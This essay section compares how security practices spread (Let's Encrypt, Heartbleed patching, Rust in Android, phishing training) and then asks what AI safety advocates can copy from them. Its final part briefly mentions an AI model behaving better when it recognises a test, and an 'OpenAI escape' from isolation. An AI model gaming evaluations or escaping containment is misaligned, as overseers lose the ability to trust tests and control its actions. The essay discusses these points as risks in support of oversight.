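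The survey can't show that watching a colleague causes anyone to adopt a tool, since people who already use one tend to meet others who do. Also, nearly half of the tool users in the sample came from the mailing lists, and people on a list about a tool have seen what others do with it. This probably inflated the top figure, but it can't have created the whole link, because the team kept only statements that already predicted tool use among the company developers.

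When the team put all the statements into one model, having seen others use the tools was still the strongest predictor of use. But agreeing with a very similar statement, that it was easy to observe others using them, now predicted less use. The team suspected that its method of filling in missing answers might have caused this. The exact ranking is therefore uncertain, though the general result fits Rogers's view that visible innovations spread faster.

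Bosses mattered about as much as peers. In the interviews, every developer whose employer required security tools used them. The team also asked 85 of the company developers whom they would trust for information about a tool. They typically said they would trust managers and other developers, were neutral about blogs, and would not trust adverts. Managers had helped to distribute the survey, which may have improved their own rating, but they had no reason to lower the rating for adverts. Advocates who want to reach programmers should probably fund demonstrations at work before buying advertising.

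### Making encryption free and automatic

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a website and its visitors so that others on the network can't read or change it. To use it, a site needs a certificate, a file used to verify the site's identity. According to Mozilla's Internet Health Report, installing one used to be difficult and could cost hundreds of dollars a year. In December 2015 the non-profit project Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates, with software that automated most of the installation.

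In its account of its first ten years, Let's Encrypt reports that the encrypted share of Firefox page loads rose from below 30% to around 80% worldwide in about five years and has stayed there since. In the United States, it is close to 95%. The starting figure depends on the date chosen, and Aas (2025), in *A Note from our Executive Director*, puts it at 39% when the project started. Google's figures for Chrome, reported in Cloudwards' *Google Chrome Will Make HTTPS Default in October 2026*, are higher, rising from 30–45% in 2015, depending on the operating system, to 95–99% in 2020 and then levelling off.

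The number of sites is a better measure of how many programmers changed their habits than these percentages, because one decision at a giant website affects more page loads than the decisions of a million small blogs. Let's Encrypt served about 46 million sites in June 2017, 192 million by early 2020 and more than 700 million in 2025. In 2020 it had 13 full-time staff and a budget of $3.35 million, or less than two cents per website.

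Browser makers also pushed websites to use encryption. In early 2017, Threatpost reported that Chrome and Firefox had started to warn people about unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or other sensitive details. Website owners who had never thought about eavesdroppers now had to worry about visitors seeing "Not secure". Free certificates and browser warnings arrived so close together that nobody can say how much each contributed, and Aas doesn't claim all the credit. Changelog's *Let's Encrypt has issued 1 billion certificates* quotes Let's Encrypt's own explanation that "Nothing drives adoption like ease of use".

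The sites that still lack encryption offer some support for this. Cloudwards reports that most of Chrome's remaining unencrypted traffic goes to private sites, such as pages inside a company's network, where certificates are still complicated to obtain. Owners of private sites may also see less danger, so difficulty isn't the only possible explanation.

The next step relies even less on persuasion. In *HTTPS by default*, Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) announced that from October 2026 Chrome would ask users for permission before first opening any public site without encryption. This prompt can make visitors hesitate even if they don't know what HTTPS is, which gives site owners a reason to adopt encryption even if they don't care about privacy.

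### A bug with a name and a logo

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that many websites used for encryption. An attacker could send a server a short message, ask for it back and overstate its length. The server would return the message along with whatever came next in its memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. A security firm that had found the bug bought the address heartbleed.com two days before the public announcement in April 2014. With its memorable name and bleeding-heart logo, the bug became world news.

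In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimate that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular websites were vulnerable at first. All but five of the top 100 sites were safe within 22 hours, and all of the top 500 were safe within 48 hours. Across the top million, 11.5% of encrypted sites were still vulnerable after two days and 3.1% after eight weeks, with little improvement after the first two weeks.

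The publicity was less effective at getting site owners to replace their certificates, the harder part of the repair. Security experts advised doing this as well as updating the software, because an attacker might already have copied a site's secret key. Of the popular sites still vulnerable two days after the announcement, only 10% replaced their certificates within a month, and 14% of those kept the same key, so the new certificate gave them no protection. Northeastern University's *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations* (2014) reports that 67% of the vulnerable Extended Validation certificates, which require stricter identity checks, had not been replaced weeks after the announcement.

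Durumeric and colleagues compared Heartbleed with a 2008 bug in the Debian operating system that made encryption keys easy to guess. Operators patched Heartbleed somewhat faster than they had fixed the Debian bug, and the team thought publicity had helped. But fixing the Debian bug also required a new key, and operators were slower to change their certificates after Heartbleed than after the Debian bug. They may have skipped that step because they couldn't be sure anyone had stolen their key.

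Three weeks after the announcement, the team ran an experiment. It found email contacts for the networks that still had vulnerable servers, left out devices that their owners probably couldn't fix, and randomly divided 4,648 contacts into two halves. The first half received an email that listed their vulnerable machines and linked to instructions. Eight days later, 39.5% of them had fixed at least one machine, compared with 26.8% of the second half, who had not yet received the email. The second half caught up after getting the same message.

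Seventeen of the operators who had replied favourably answered a short survey. All of them had known about Heartbleed before the email came, and all said their organisations had already acted on it. When explaining why some servers were still vulnerable, they most often said that their own scans had missed the machines or that they didn't control them directly. These operators were probably among the most conscientious recipients, so others may have known less. But at least some operators benefited from a list of their own vulnerable machines, and more publicity would not have helped them.

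### A language that prevents the mistake

Memory safety means that a program can read and write only the parts of memory it is supposed to use. Heartbleed was a memory safety bug in OpenSSL, which is written in C, a language that leaves programmers to check memory access themselves. Rust, a newer language, automatically checks for most memory errors, many of them before the program can run.

Enthusiasts have recommended Rust for years, but the best figures on its adoption come from Google, whose policy lets programmers write new parts of its Android phone software in Rust instead of C or C++. Google (2022) reported that about 21% of new Android 13 code in these three languages was in Rust. By 2025, Google's own Android programmers were adding slightly more Rust than C++.

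Over the same period, memory safety bugs fell from 76% of Android's new vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025, according to Privacy Guides' *Less Than 20% of New Vulnerabilities in Android are Memory Safety Related* (2025). The number of these bugs also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the percentage did not fall just because other kinds of bug had become more common.

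Vander Stoep (2025) estimates in *Rust in Android* that Rust code has less than a thousandth as many memory safety bugs per line as C and C++ code. Google had found one such bug in about 5 million lines of Rust, before release, compared with a historical rate of around 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. One bug is a very small sample for estimating a rate, and people have had much longer to search the older code, but even if the Rust code contains 100 bugs for every one found, it still has a fiftieth as many per line.

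Google also made the change easier by not asking anyone to rewrite all the old code. Its engineers had noticed that older code tends to have fewer vulnerabilities than new code, so they concentrated on new code. Programmers also had reasons to switch that were unrelated to security. Google had to undo medium and large changes in Rust about a quarter as often as those in C++, and reviewing Rust code took about 25% less time. These figures are Google's own, and the parts its teams chose to write in Rust may have been easier. However, many of the same engineers worked in both languages, so differences in skill probably don't explain the gap.

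### Teaching people to spot the danger

Phishing training is meant to protect people mainly by telling them about a threat, without making the safe choice easier. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. The employer randomly assigned them to five groups of about 3,950 and sent each person one fake phishing email a month for eight months, using ten different messages in all. In four groups, anyone who clicked on the link saw a training page, either static or interactive, and either general or about the email that had fooled them. In the fifth, people who clicked saw only an error message.

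On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the group without training. The wording of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, but almost 31% clicked on one about holiday policy. By the end, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

The employer also required everyone to complete a security course each year. People who had just finished it were no better at avoiding the fake emails than people who had taken it many months earlier. Nobody had randomised the timing of the course, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups.

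The effect was small partly because people saw the training only if they clicked, so many members of the trained groups received none for months. Even then, more than half of the visits to a training page lasted ten seconds or less, and people completed only 24% of the sessions. Those who had finished an interactive session were later 19% less likely to click than others in the interactive groups, but people who finish may be more careful anyway. The trial shows that this kind of training achieves little as employers normally run it, but not that it would fail if people followed the lesson.

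The trial's participants were hospital staff, not programmers, and all of them had already heard of phishing. Many programmers have now heard of AI risk, so the trial may be a fair guide to how another reminder would affect them.

The emails about Heartbleed were also just messages, yet in a randomised test they raised the share of operators who acted by 12.7 percentage points. The two results aren't directly comparable because they measure different things, but the tasks help to explain the gap. Each operator received a list of particular machines and had to apply a tested repair once, whereas a hospital employee has to recognise a new trick every time while busy with something else. The changes that look largest, in encryption and memory safety, happened where someone had lowered the cost or changed the default. Neither had a comparison group, so the evidence for those methods is less rigorous.

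### What AI safety can copy

Some AI safety measures already resemble security tools. A programmer who uses AI agents can run them in an isolated environment, give them access only to the files they need, log what they do, and require a person's approval before they delete data or spend money. A team that trains models can run published tests for deception before each release. Colleagues can see these steps and copy them, and the team gets test results the same day. Companies that make agent software could also turn isolation on by default, which would protect users who have never read about AI risk.

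Programmers also have ordinary reasons to want such tools, because an agent can wipe a database. Like the cleaning-robot problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, these precautions could spread widely without increasing agreement with warnings about AI risk. That would satisfy advocates who mainly want AI systems under better control but disappoint those who want programmers to support a slowdown.

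The comparison breaks down over the problem the tools are meant to fix. When the security campaigns began, people had already used phishing and memory bugs to break into computers, and a scan could show whether a server had Heartbleed. AI has never caused a catastrophe on the scale advocates fear, and researchers don't agree on what would prevent one. No existing test can show that a much more capable system would leave people in control. Unlike a server being scanned, an AI model that recognises a test might behave better than it would elsewhere. Isolation can also fail, as the OpenAI escape showed.

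Without a reliable test, people can easily believe they are protected when they aren't. The website owners who installed a new certificate with the old key were no safer, even though they had done the visible part of the job. An AI company could make the same mistake on a larger scale if it ran every popular safety test but none of them measured the danger that matters.

Security campaigns can also succeed without reaching everyone. When 3% of popular encrypted sites remained vulnerable to Heartbleed, most of the harm fell on those sites and their users. If a single reckless AI developer could cause a global catastrophe, 97% adoption of safety practices would not be enough. Very few organisations build the most advanced AI, however, so advocates' task is closer to reaching the top 500 websites than the top million. Those 500 sites all fixed Heartbleed within two days, but the fix was free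 and they had nothing to gain by waiting, whereas an AI company that delays a more powerful model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

Browser makers could change that kind of calculation for websites because almost all visitors used one of a few browsers. Makers of agent software have similar power over the programmers who use it. The leading AI companies answer to fewer people: their chip and data-centre suppliers, their largest customers, and governments. A supplier or a minister could insist on outside testing before a new model is trained, but would probably need to be convinced of the danger first.
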